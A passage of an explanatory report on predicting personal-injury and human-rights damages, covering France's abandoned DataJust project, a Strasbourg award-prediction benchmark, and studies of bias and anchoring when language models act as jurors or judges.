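The decree had about ten weeks left to run. ActuIA, citing the magazine *Acteurs Publics*, attributed the decision to complexity. It reported that the database was skewed because it left out first-instance judgments, and that studying and preventing bias well enough to reach an "indisputable level of performance" would have taken too many resources.

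Two members of parliament asked about DataJust, but their questions lapsed without an answer when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022. In *Justice prédictive DataJust*, Patrick Hetzel (2022) asked why the trial had ended, what it had cost and whether the ministry meant to keep data that the decree required it to erase. In *Avancée du développement de DataJust*, Typhanie Degois (2022) asked in March how the project was progressing.

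The June slides give more detail. Before the trial, the ministry had told the Assemblée nationale that open court data would be complete and unbiased enough to train reliable algorithms, but the annotators found otherwise.

Judgments often lacked basic facts. Some gave no date of birth or consolidation, and others omitted the medical scores for certain heads of damage. Without the victim's age, an award for permanent disability is hard to interpret.

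Judges also compensated losses that the Dintilhac classification does not list, such as schooling missed before consolidation and *impréparation*, the shock of suffering a medical complication that the doctor never mentioned as a risk. The team put these sums in a separate category.

The most serious problem for the figures was that an award often differs from the value the court put on the harm. In an invented example, if a court values a patient's suffering at €50,000 but finds that the surgeon's mistake deprived her of only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding it, it awards €20,000. If it values a cyclist's suffering at €50,000 but holds him 25 per cent to blame, it awards €37,500. The recorded amount is also lower than the court's valuation when several people share responsibility and the judgment records only what one of them must pay. A program that reads only the final line would therefore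 record a different value in each case, even if the suffering was the same.

These errors all make the recorded awards too low. If a quarter of the judgments in a database contained reductions that averaged one half, the average award would be 12.5 per cent too low. An official reference with that error would understate every victim's claim, including the claims of people who were not at fault. The annotators therefore entered the unreduced amount by hand or excluded the case. They also recorded what the victim was due before deducting sums that went to other payers, such as social security.

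The ministry concluded that automation still needed heavy human supervision, that too few decisions were available for the number of parameters in each, and that the techniques of the time could not guarantee fully reliable results.

### What a language model could fix

The ministry stopped the project ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Better models would help most with reading the judgments. A current language model can find the sums claimed, offered and awarded in a long judgment without six lawyers preparing examples first. It can also identify a head of loss that is not on its list. Someone would still have to decide whether impréparation is a separate loss or part of suffering, because that changes the range for suffering.

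A model can also undo a reduction for a lost chance when the judgment states the percentage. Dividing €20,000 by 0.4, for example, gives the full €50,000. This step needs careful checking because a model that regularly overlooked lost chances would lower the whole reference, whereas misreading one judgment in fifty at random would hardly change the median award.

When a judge leaves out a victim's date of birth, a model can only infer the age from other details. It can infer that a victim who was "about to start university" was around eighteen, but a wrong guess would look the same as a fact in the finished table. A sensible design would make the model quote the passage that supports each entry and leave the entry blank if there is none. Medical reports would fill many of the gaps, but using them would mean collecting more of the sensitive data that La Quadrature du Net objected to.

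The shortage of cases arises mostly from dividing them into many small groups. If the ministry had 6,000 usable decisions and wanted separate ranges for seven levels of suffering, four age groups, five causes of injury and two court systems, it would have 280 combinations, with an average of 21 decisions in each. Adding the victim's sex and whether they were already ill would make 1,120 combinations, with an average of about five decisions in each and fewer still for rare, severe injuries. Statisticians can combine information across groups, for example by assuming that age affects awards in the same way whatever the cause of injury. The estimates then depend on that assumption, and the figure for a claimant with an unusual injury comes mostly from cases unlike hers.

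Automated reading would make it practical to add first-instance judgments, which would enlarge the sample and correct for the fact that people who appeal are not typical. An earlier statistical study of bodily injury awards by the University of Savoie Mont Blanc covered only a little over 1,000 appeal decisions, according to an interview published as *DataJust*. Claims settled without a judgment would still be missing, apart from the offers that judges happen to mention.

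Petitprez and Bigot point out that a judge's written reasons are not a full record of how the judge decided, a limit that better reading of judgments would not remove. French judges deliberate in secret, and the text leaves out the hunches, sympathies and doubts that helped to settle the sum. A model can learn that two similar victims received €8,000 and €14,000, but the judgments may not explain the gap. The model could generate a plausible explanation anyway, which would make some of the noise look like a principle.

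The ministry may also have set itself too high a standard. Nobody guarantees that the references French lawyers already use are completely reliable, so comparing DataJust's accuracy with theirs would have been a fairer test. The slides contain no such comparison.

### After DataJust

French practitioners kept using the unofficial tools. The best known is the appeal courts' indicative reference, by the judge Benoît Mornet, a new edition of which came out in September 2024. It follows the Dintilhac heads and suggests ranges for many of them. For suffering endured, a medical expert gives a score from 1 to 7, and each score corresponds to a range in euros. Lawyers can name and criticise the reference's author, and anyone can read its tables, but it can still produce the repetition that Petitprez and Bigot feared from an algorithm.

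Official interest in AI has shifted towards other tasks. In 2025, working groups at the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, and at the justice ministry reported on AI in the courts, and both concentrated mainly on help with searching, summarising and drafting. A search tool that shows a judge ten similar judgments can also influence an award through which ten it selects, but the judge can at least read them and see how the cases differ.

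The ministry's assumption that a reference would lead to more settlements also remains unconfirmed. In January 2025, IERDJ's *Liste des recherches en cours* (2025), a list of current projects from the French public institute for research on law and justice, included an empirical study of whether decision aids make bodily injury claims easier to settle.

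## Predicting awards at the European Court of Human Rights

Since DataJust ended, researchers elsewhere have kept trying to predict awards from judgments. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg suits this work because it publishes its judgments, has no public table of sums, and awards money for harms as different as torture and a trial that took too long. In September 2026, researchers at the universities of Sheffield and Birmingham released ECtHR-NPD, the benchmark presented in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, to test how well software can predict these awards.

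### "On an equitable basis"

People who believe a European state has violated their human rights can apply to the Court once they have exhausted domestic remedies. If the Court finds a violation, Article 41 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows it to award "just satisfaction". This can cover financial losses, legal costs and nonpecuniary damage.

The European Court of Human Rights sets out its rules for these claims in *Demandes de satisfaction équitable*, a practice direction whose current version dates from June 2022. The Court accepts that nonpecuniary damage cannot be calculated precisely, and it does not expect applicants to prove their suffering. It starts from internal principles drawn from its past awards, then considers the seriousness, duration and consequences of the violation. It also takes account of the state's economy, so the same suffering can bring different sums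 in different countries. In repetitive cases it can use reference amounts from an earlier leading judgment, which is close to using a schedule.

Two other rules make awards harder to predict. The Court does not award more than the applicant claims, and it can award nothing if it decides that the finding of a violation is enough redress.

The Court's reasons for making an award may explain little about its amount, as *Nagmetov v. Russia* shows. A father complained that his son had died through an unlawful and excessive use of lethal force. According to the text on BAILII, the first panel of judges noted that he had not claimed just satisfaction, but awarded it anyway. In 2017 the Grand Chamber, the Court's largest panel, awarded him €50,000 "on an equitable basis". According to a summary by the Dutch legal publisher Sdu, it reasoned that the violation was particularly serious, that nothing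 could undo it, and that the father had no reasonable prospect of compensation in Russia. These are good reasons for paying him something, but they would support €30,000 or €80,000 equally well.

Fikfak (2020), in *Non-pecuniary damages before the European Court of Human Rights*, reports rumours that the Court keeps internal tables for damages. The Court has refused to publish any, saying they would limit its discretion and lead to more disputes. The lack of published tables also affects national courts. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court, following a policy of mirroring Strasbourg's relatively low awards, cut an award for loss of liberty from £10,000 to £6,500 without explaining how it reached the new figure.

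*Measuring violations of human rights* (2016), by Szilvia Altwicker-Hámori, Tilmann Altwicker and Anne Peters, analysed 929 cases and found that the size of an award was associated with the intensity of the violation, the state responsible and whether the applicant was a person or an organisation. The study rejects the common view that the awards are unpredictable. But a factor associated with awards across hundreds of cases can still predict individual awards poorly, as injury severity did for jury awards in Florida and Kansas City.

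### What the models could see

The Sheffield and Birmingham researchers started with 18,367 judgments in English. They removed those with no violation and those where they could not isolate the nonpecuniary award, which left 14,575.

For each case, the researchers gave a model the Court's account of the facts, the articles of the Convention that the state had violated, details such as the country and year, and figures on the size of the state's economy. They withheld the applicant's claim, the government's reply, the Court's reasoning on compensation, and the order to pay, from which the model could have copied the amount.

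The researchers also divided the cases by date. They used 10,217 judgments up to July 2019 to train the methods that needed training, the next 1,461 to choose between versions, and the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026, as the test. The split resembles a lawyer's position in forecasting a new award from past ones. It also makes the task harder, because the Court's caseload changed. The share of cases with no award rose from 22 per cent in the training data to 33 per cent in the test, and the share with at least six applicants rose from 6 to 19 per cent.

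### How to measure a miss

The main measure is the *mean absolute error*, which is the average difference between the predicted and actual awards, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. In the invented example below, program A predicts €5,000 for every case, while program B bases its predictions on the facts.

| Actual award | A's guess | A's error | B's guess | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
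| €0 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €0 |
| €5,000 | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 | €0 |
| €8,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 | €8,000 | €0 |
| €60,000 | €5,000 | €55,000 | €140,000 | €80,000 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **€15,750** | | **€20,000** |

Program A scores better, although Program B is exactly right in three cases out of four. The measure counts every euro of error equally, so one very large error can outweigh many good predictions.

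### A constant guess beats GPT-5.4

The simplest method in the benchmark predicts €3,200, the median award in the training data, for every case. No other constant would have had a lower mean absolute error on the training cases. The table compares this method with some of the others.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, using extracted features of the case | €9,881 | €2,315 |
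| Median award in the 20 most similar judgments | €10,177 | €3,150 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning step by step | €10,782 | €4,500 |
| Always guessing €3,200 | €11,006 | €3,200 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step | €16,266 | €5,000 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | €25,438 | €4,800 |

CatBoost is a conventional machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It used features such as the violated articles and the number of applicants, and its average error was only about 10 per cent lower than that of the constant guess. Its advantage over the median of 20 similar judgments was small enough to be due to chance. A lawyer could read those 20 judgments, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer the more opaque method.

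The step-by-step prompt, which the researchers wrote with a legal expert, had the model consider the factors in the case, the possibility of a zero award and the number of applicants before choosing a sum. It cut GPT-5.4's average error by more than a third but made Qwen3.5-Plus, a larger model from the same family as the one in the table, somewhat less accurate. Adding as many as five similar judgments, with their awards and the Court's reasoning, raised GPT-5.4's average error back up to €22,051.

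GPT-5.4 was more accurate in ordinary cases than its average error suggests. When asked directly, it missed by no more than €4,800 in half the cases, but in the worst 5 per cent it missed by at least €104,000, compared with about €38,000 for CatBoost. The researchers found that its figure was within 50 per cent of the award in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for CatBoost. GPT-5.4 therefore resembles program B, which is often reasonably close but occasionally very wrong. This may not reassure an applicant, who cannot tell beforehand which kind of answer she has received.

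The researchers ran each language model once per setting, so small differences between the models mean little. The judgments are public, and some may have been in the models' training data. That would tend to inflate the models' scores, which makes the weak results more striking.

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models by early December 2026. Newer models may well avoid the most extreme errors, since language models have improved quickly at other tasks. But larger models were not consistently better in this test, and some of the difficulty comes from missing information that better reasoning cannot supply.

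### Nothing, a great deal, or one sum for 195 people

Zero awards are the clearest example of missing information. Across the whole dataset, the Court gave no money in 3,567 cases. In 58 per cent of these it held that finding a violation was sufficient, and in 36 per cent the applicant had not claimed nonpecuniary damages. Most of the rest failed because the applicant had not substantiated the claim or had broken a procedural rule.

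When asked directly, GPT-5.4 recognised almost none of the 953 zero awards in the test. These errors do not show that it misjudged anyone's suffering, because the Court often awards nothing for reasons to do with how the claim was made. A prisoner who suffered terribly can receive nothing because his lawyer missed a deadline, and an account of what happened in his cell would not reveal that.

The 118 cases with awards above €50,000 made up about 4 per cent of the test but just over half of CatBoost's total error. Its predictions for them were off by almost €126,000 on average. Without these cases, its mean absolute error would have been about €5,000. Very large awards often concern the gravest harms, so a tool that looked acceptable in routine cases could be least reliable for the people who had suffered most.

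The researchers think part of the problem is how language models learn numbers. A model normally learns to predict the next piece of text, and this training does not directly penalise larger numerical errors more heavily, even though an error of €500,000 is a hundred times worse than one of €5,000 for whoever pays. The researchers suggest methods designed for amounts, such as predicting first whether there will be an award and then its size.

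Cases with many applicants caused some of the most extreme errors. In one case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each, but the recorded award was €12,500. In another with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million, but the Court awarded €7,500. That one error would add about €515 to a model's average error over all 2,897 cases.

The Court often sets one sum for the whole case rather than valuing each person's harm separately, and sometimes only a few of the applicants have made a valid claim. Multiplying by the number of applicants can therefore give the wrong total, and the step-by-step prompt included an instruction not to do it.

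The second example is also worth checking against the judgment, because if the Court had awarded €7,500 to each of the 195 people, the total would have been €1,462,500 and the model would have been almost right. The researchers tested whether sums per applicant matched the totals, but they accept that some errors may remain, particularly in judgments with many applicants.

### When agents could read the claims

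In a separate experiment, the researchers tested agents, which are models that can take several steps and use tools before answering. These agents could search earlier judgments and a database of legal guidance. The researchers ran them once with the usual information and once with the applicant's claim and the Court's reasoning on compensation added. They still withheld the final sum and the order to pay.

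| Agent | Error with the usual information | Error with claims and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | €18,220 | €8,810 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | €16,571 | €8,819 |

The error fell by about half. The agents may have anchored on the claims, as jurors do on a plaintiff's request, but the experiment cannot show this because the Court often reveals in its reasoning whether it awarded anything, for example by stating that the finding of a violation is sufficient. Both agents had missed nearly all the zero awards before, but identified them almost perfectly once they could read this passage.

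A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that recognising zero awards could account for more than nine-tenths of MiniMax-M2.7's improvement when it was given the claims and the reasoning. With the usual information, its predictions for the 953 zero awards were off by €21,977 on average. Getting all of those right and changing nothing else would have lowered its overall error to about €9,340, compared with €8,819 when it had the claims and the reasoning. By the same arithmetic, CatBoost's error would have been about €8,860 if the only added information had been which applicants received nothing. The claims and the reasoning seem to have done surprisingly little to reduce the average error on the amounts themselves.

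Any help the claims gave need not reflect bias. The Court does not normally award more than the applicant claims, so a model that lowers its figure from €10,000 to €6,000 when given a claim of €6,000 is applying a rule. Claims can also help predict awards where courts cut them heavily. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?* reports that, in a set of fatal medical negligence cases, courts awarded on average about 18 per cent of the sums claimed, yet differences in the claims accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in the awards. This correlation cannot show how much of the link was due to anchoring.

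To test anchoring directly, researchers would give a model the same facts several times and change only the amount claimed, keeping it high enough that the legal limit did not matter. They would also have to withhold the Court's reasoning. If the predicted award for one man's unlawful detention rose when his claim went from €50,000 to €500,000, the severity of his detention could not be the cause.

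### Late flights and fatal accidents

Earlier systems for narrower types of case look far more accurate. *Regression applied to legal judgments to predict compensation for immaterial damage* (Dal Pont, Sabo and colleagues, 2023) uses 928 judgments on delayed flights, lost baggage and similar airline problems from a Brazilian small-claims court. *Legal Judgment Prediction Based on Machine Learning* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) covers 483 people who claimed in one Taiwanese district court for mental suffering after a relative died in a car accident.

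The last row of the table uses R², the share of the variation in awards that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

| | Strasbourg, CatBoost | Brazilian airline claims | Taiwanese fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any human rights violation | Failures in air travel | Death of a close relative |
| Claim or judge's reasoning included? | No | Yes, the reasoning | Yes, the claim |
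| Were some awkward cases left out? | Awards that could not be isolated | Unusual cases | Claims that failed |
| R² | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The best Brazilian system had a mean absolute error of 803 reais, about 13 per cent of the average award. CatBoost's error in Strasbourg was about 84 per cent of the average. Much of this gap probably comes from the narrower subject of the Brazilian cases. Most of the airline passengers in them had suffered one of a few mishaps, and the standard deviation of their awards was only about half the average. In Strasbourg the standard deviation was about four times the average, because the same test covers both slow court proceedings and killings by the state.

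But the narrower studies also used easier tests. Dal Pont and colleagues removed the judge's final decision from each text but left the reasoning that led to it. They also got their best result by removing unusual cases from the entire dataset, including the test set. A passenger who wants a forecast cannot know in advance whether the judge will treat her case as unusual.

In Taiwan, the most important input was the sum the plaintiff had claimed, which legally caps the award there too. Hsieh and colleagues left out plaintiffs who lost, so their software never had to identify the zero awards that caused so much trouble in Strasbourg. They also divided the plaintiffs at random without keeping families together, so a victim's son could be in the training data and her daughter in the test data. Since judges may well give siblings similar sums, the software's predictions could have been based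 partly on family membership.

American researchers had much more data. *Scenario analytics* (2017), by Conrad and Al-Kofahi, used one of a group of jury-verdict databases that together hold nearly half a million records. Their system was meant to help lawyers decide whether to sue, whether to choose a judge or a jury, and which strategy to follow. But as with DataJust, the number of closely similar cases matters more to a claimant than the total number.

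Narrowing the subject therefore seems to help, but these studies cannot show by how much. Measuring the effect would require testing the same method, with the same kind of information, on one type of violation at a time. A fair comparison would also keep the failed claims and the unusual cases.

### An accurate prediction of a wrong award

The Sheffield and Birmingham researchers point out that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts. If any sum from €8,000 to €12,000 would be reasonable for a month of unlawful detention and the Court chose €8,000, a prediction of €12,000 counts as a €4,000 error, although a judge could properly have awarded it. They suggest that future tests also check whether a prediction falls within a reasonable range, but someone would first have to set the limits of each range.

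A perfect score would not be desirable if the aim were to improve awards, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the Court's inconsistencies. Suppose two people suffered identical detentions and the Court gave one €6,000 and the other €10,000 for no good reason. A program that predicted €8,000 for each would be wrong by €2,000 both times, but it would treat the two people alike. The Court, like a jury, normally decides each case only once, so nobody can tell how much of its variation is noise, or how close CatBoost comes to the best score any method could achieve.

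An accurate model also reproduces any bias in the awards. Some English lawyers might conclude that Strasbourg's awards are too low compared with ordinary damages in England. The recorded amounts can also be lower than the Court's own valuation of the harm. If the Court thought a case was worth €8,000 but the applicant asked for only €3,000, the database would contain €3,000. French officials had a similar problem with DataJust, where awards reflected reductions for fault and lost chances.

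In the Taiwanese study, the victim's age was among the most useful inputs, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest that judges regard the death of an old person as less painful for the family. Including age may well improve a forecast, but a daughter who lost her eighty-year-old mother could still object that the forecast reflects a general opinion about old people's deaths and not her own grief.

For reasons like these, the Strasbourg benchmark paper rules out using the benchmark for legal advice, for anchoring settlements or for automated judicial decisions. It adds that compensation helps to determine which injuries and victims the law recognises, so a model trained on past awards may leave out the same injuries and victims that those awards did.

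Lawyers can already buy tools that serve some of these purposes. Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026) describes an American product that, according to its makers, predicts a case's value within ten seconds of receiving the medical records and other documents. It draws on verdicts and published settlements, and it can automatically write a demand letter to the insurer that includes the predicted value.

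## Language models in the role of juror or judge

The software in the Strasbourg benchmark had to forecast what one court would award. People can also give a general chatbot the facts of an injury and ask it to decide what the victim should get, as a juror or judge would. The sum then depends on how the model learned in training to convert suffering into money.

No published study appears to have measured how widely language models' pain-and-suffering awards vary when the same question is repeated, how far a lawyer's demand moves them, or whether they change with the victim's race, sex or country. The evidence below is indirect and comes from related tasks, such as judging guilt, setting compensation for discrimination and putting a price on a long wait. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and a result for GPT-4o may not hold for its successors.

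### The closest tests

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models from 2025 whether a company had discriminated against its employees and, if so, how much compensation they should receive. Liu adapted the facts from a real case against Goldman Sachs and changed only the company's prestige. Each average below comes from about ten answers, each in a separate chat.

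| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

The models' sums for the ordinary company differed by a factor of almost three. Sums also varied a lot between runs of the same model, from $8 million to $35 million for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and from $20 million to $325 million for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

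With so few runs, one answer can change the result. Gemini's $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because its ten awards against the other company average $24.3 million and so total only $243 million. Without that award, the remaining nine against the prestigious company average about $47 million, and Gemini's ratio falls to 1.9, in line with the other models.

Liu calls the gap between the companies a halo effect and compares it with a threefold gap in human awards. Some of the gap between the companies may be reasonable, because a prestigious employer probably pays more, so its employees may have lost more in wages. The question covered compensation as a whole, so the sums probably include lost pay as well as compensation for distress.

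*Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain* (2024), which predates *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, reports GPT-4's estimates of compensation in five Taiwanese cases about lost fingers. GPT-4 matched three awards exactly and missed the other two by 10,000 Taiwan dollars, or about 4 per cent. In those two cases, it estimated 260,000 for the loss of a thumb and two fingers and 250,000 for the loss of a thumb and three fingers, when the real awards were the other way round. The predictions are very accurate by the usual measures of error, but they would give less money to the person with the worse injury.

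Vendors already sell AI mock juries for injury claims. *For The Defense* describes a March 2026 demonstration with a fictional plaintiff who falls off a mechanical bull, breaks her leg in a later crash and seeks damages for pain and suffering. The account comes from a vendor and covers only one case, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Three models on a jury

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of language models with human jurors. It used an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial that Fraser and colleagues had given to human mock jurors in 2023. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the accuser reported the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read every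 version 32 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100.

| | Average probability of guilt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human mock jurors | 58.8 | 22.1 to 31.9, depending on the version |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 9.6 |
| o1 | 66.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 2.7 |

The models were far more consistent than the people. The difference is larger than the table shows, because each model's figure covers all 24 versions and so includes its reactions to different facts. Claude's very small spread may partly reflect its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Sun and colleagues set it to 0.5 for Claude and 1.0 for the other two models.

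The models gave slightly higher probabilities of guilt than people did, but they convicted in only 21 per cent of their answers, compared with 49 per cent for people. They seem to have required more certainty before convicting. Similarly, jurors can agree on how serious an injury is but convert that judgement into different dollar amounts.

The models were consistent but not neutral. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, 1.25 times as high for a dentist as for a landscaper, and 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. The human jurors had also been harsher on White defendants and on men with several accusers, but the defendant's job had no robust effect on their judgments. Several independent accusations can be real evidence, so the effect of additional accusers is not simply a bias, but it is harder to justify treating a defendant's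 job as a reason to convict.

The effect of status changed direction with the format of the question. When o1 was given two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's job, it consistently picked the lower-status man as more likely to be guilty. When the models were given one transcript at a time, they assigned the higher-status man a higher probability of guilt. A developer who tested for bias in only one format would have corrected in the wrong direction for the other.

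Nicholas Schweitzer and Jessica Salerno tested commercially available AI mock jurors on two cases in 2025 and reached a less favourable conclusion about consistency. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes their finding that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and also "differ among each other and even within themselves". This does not necessarily conflict with the study by Sun and colleagues, who sent the same prompt to a plain model, while a commercial product may add its own instructions or simulate a panel of different people. Holland & Hart's commentator recommends using human jury consultants instead, whose work is threatened by AI jurors.

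In a mock trial in October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served together on a jury. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, all three acquitted the teenage defendant because they saw too little evidence that he shared the criminal intent of others at the scene. In the real case behind the mock trial, the judge had convicted quickly, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. One case cannot show who was right. The three models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent jurors would be.

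### Whether the victim's identity changes the sum

Human valuations of pain depend on who is hurt. In *Biased Evaluation of Pain and Suffering Damages*, Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz (2025) gave participants descriptions of head and knee injuries and varied the victim's race and gender. Participants thought that White victims suffered more than Black victims from the same head injury, and they awarded Black men significantly less for pain and suffering. A model trained on awards like these could reproduce the gap.

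Telling a model that a patient is Black is not enough to test it for racial bias, because developers train models to avoid obvious discrimination. An earlier audit of pain management by Young and colleagues found no effect when the prompt stated the patient's race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore compares explicit labels with names alone, keeping the rest of each case identical. It covers four races and two sexes, and its cases include 50 that clinicians wrote. A study of damages could use the same design but ask for a sum of money instead of a pain rating.

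*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examined the sums, up to a limit of $25, that five models accepted as compensation for the time of people in 193 countries. All five accepted the highest sums for Europeans and generally the lowest for people in African countries. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures ranged from $1 to the $25 limit.

If the money were for lost earnings, differences in wages would justify some of the gap between the awards a model suggests for people of different nationalities. The European Court of Human Rights also openly adjusts its awards to the economy of the respondent state. But if a Swiss tourist and a Malawian tourist each broke a leg in the same London bus crash, it would be wrong for a model to suggest less for the Malawian because of her nationality.

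### Models on the bench

The legal scholar Eric Posner, who with Sunstein had proposed a commission on the value of grief, also tested a language model as a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

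GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Law students had behaved the same way, but the professional judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, and none worked.

A follow-up concerned a complex question about which jurisdiction's law applied. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that human judges had reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models had applied the rules consistently and without error. He doubted that this made them good judges. He argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which often differs from judges' real motives. In close cases, he would prefer a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

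In a larger study of the same question, Katz and Zamir (2026, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against fairness in the particular case. The models mostly ignored fairness when prompted to follow the law, and ignored the law when prompted to do justice. Their decisions also varied much less than the people's.

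This would be useful with the whiplash tariff, where the judge only has to find the right row. It is much less clear what it would mean when an American jury is told to consult its "enlightened conscience", because that instruction contains no rule to follow. An appeal judge may have good reason to ignore a defendant's sympathetic character, but the cyclist's love of hill walking is part of her loss. A model that treated such details as emotional distractions would leave out some of what the court is supposed to value.

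Katz and Zamir also found that the models were somewhat less rigid when prompted to predict a judge's decision instead of making one. A lawyer who asks what a court would award and a claimant who asks what they deserve may therefore get different sums from the same model for the same leg injury, and neither will know unless they compare answers.

### How researchers measure anchoring

The usual method is to ask a model the same question twice, once after a low number and once after a high one. The psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman devised an *anchoring index* for human subjects in 1995, and Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapts it to quantities that can differ by large factors:

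index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answer rose by the same percentage as the anchor. In Chapman and Bornstein's experiment, raising the request from $20,000 to $5 million raised the average award from about $36,000 to $440,000. That gives an index of about 0.45. Without the logarithms it would be only 0.08, although the award had risen twelvefold.

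Jhang presents each number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Subtracting the index for the random numbers from the index for the reliable ones shows whether a model distinguishes useful numbers from useless ones. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests a system called Jev with an irrelevant anchor, the total of two dice, which Jev reads before sentencing a shoplifter to between three and nine months.

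With open models, researchers can also read the probability of every possible answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) did this for questions with answers from 0 to 100 per cent, and used the probabilities to calculate each model's average answer. This makes small shifts visible without thousands of repeated queries. High anchors mostly raised the average, by amounts that varied greatly between models. But all six models were small, and none was newer than Gemma 2B, from early 2024.

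### How much anchors move newer models

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which they had drawn at random from the range below 4. Each text was the same with or without the previous score, so that score should have made no difference.

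The extra line clearly lowered the marks in seven of the eight models. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The drop of 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. With 4 as the pass mark, the extra line cut Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points. The prompts also included the information that the text was a second attempt, which may explain part of the effect.

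When Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1 more closely, they found that the presence of an earlier low score mattered much more than how low it was. They also tried two remedies, asking a model to reason step by step and warning it to disregard the earlier score. Neither reduced the effect, but they tested them on only one combination of model and scoring task.

Other studies disagree about whether better models resist anchors. Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason before answering. Takenami and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found that the stronger models still followed anchors, even when told to ignore them. So the effect has to be measured for each task and each new model release.

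### A prompt that contains the claimant's demand

Suppose a judge pastes the cyclist's file, including her lawyer's demand, into a chatbot. The table shows what different anchoring indexes would mean if the chatbot suggested $60,000 at the original demand. The indexes are invented because nobody has measured them for damages.

| Anchoring index | Suggestion if the lawyer doubles the demand | Suggestion if the lawyer asks for ten times as much |
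|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.1 | $64,300 | $75,500 |
| 0.3 | $73,900 | $119,700 |
| 0.5 | $84,900 | $189,700 |

Even an index of 0.1, which sounds harmless, would give the bold lawyer's client another $15,500 for the same leg.

A claimant's demand is a more useful guide to an award than a roll of the dice. Where the claim caps the award, as at the European Court of Human Rights, the demand can justify a lower suggested award, but never a higher one.

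A large demand may also indicate a worse injury, but it adds very little information when the prompt contains a full medical report. Once lawyers learned that a model responded to demands, they would raise them, and the figure would soon be even weaker evidence of the injury's severity.

Telling the model to ignore the demand looks unreliable, given the results for warnings. Removing the demand from the file beforehand is safer, but the same sum may appear in the pleadings, letters to the insurer and the claimant's statement. The insurer's offer would also have to be removed, or the file would contain only a low anchor.

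Comparable awards in a prompt could pull a language model's damages figure either up or down. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of earlier cases separately and found that they pushed a model's approval decisions, which did not involve injuries, in opposite directions. If the prompt in a damages case described a paralysed man who received $2 million, the large award might raise the cyclist's figure, while his much worse injury might make hers look trivial and lower it. A judge who saw only the final figure could not tell which had happened.

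### Runs, wording, models and versions

Even without an anchor, a model's sum for the leg could vary for four reasons, and each needs its own test.

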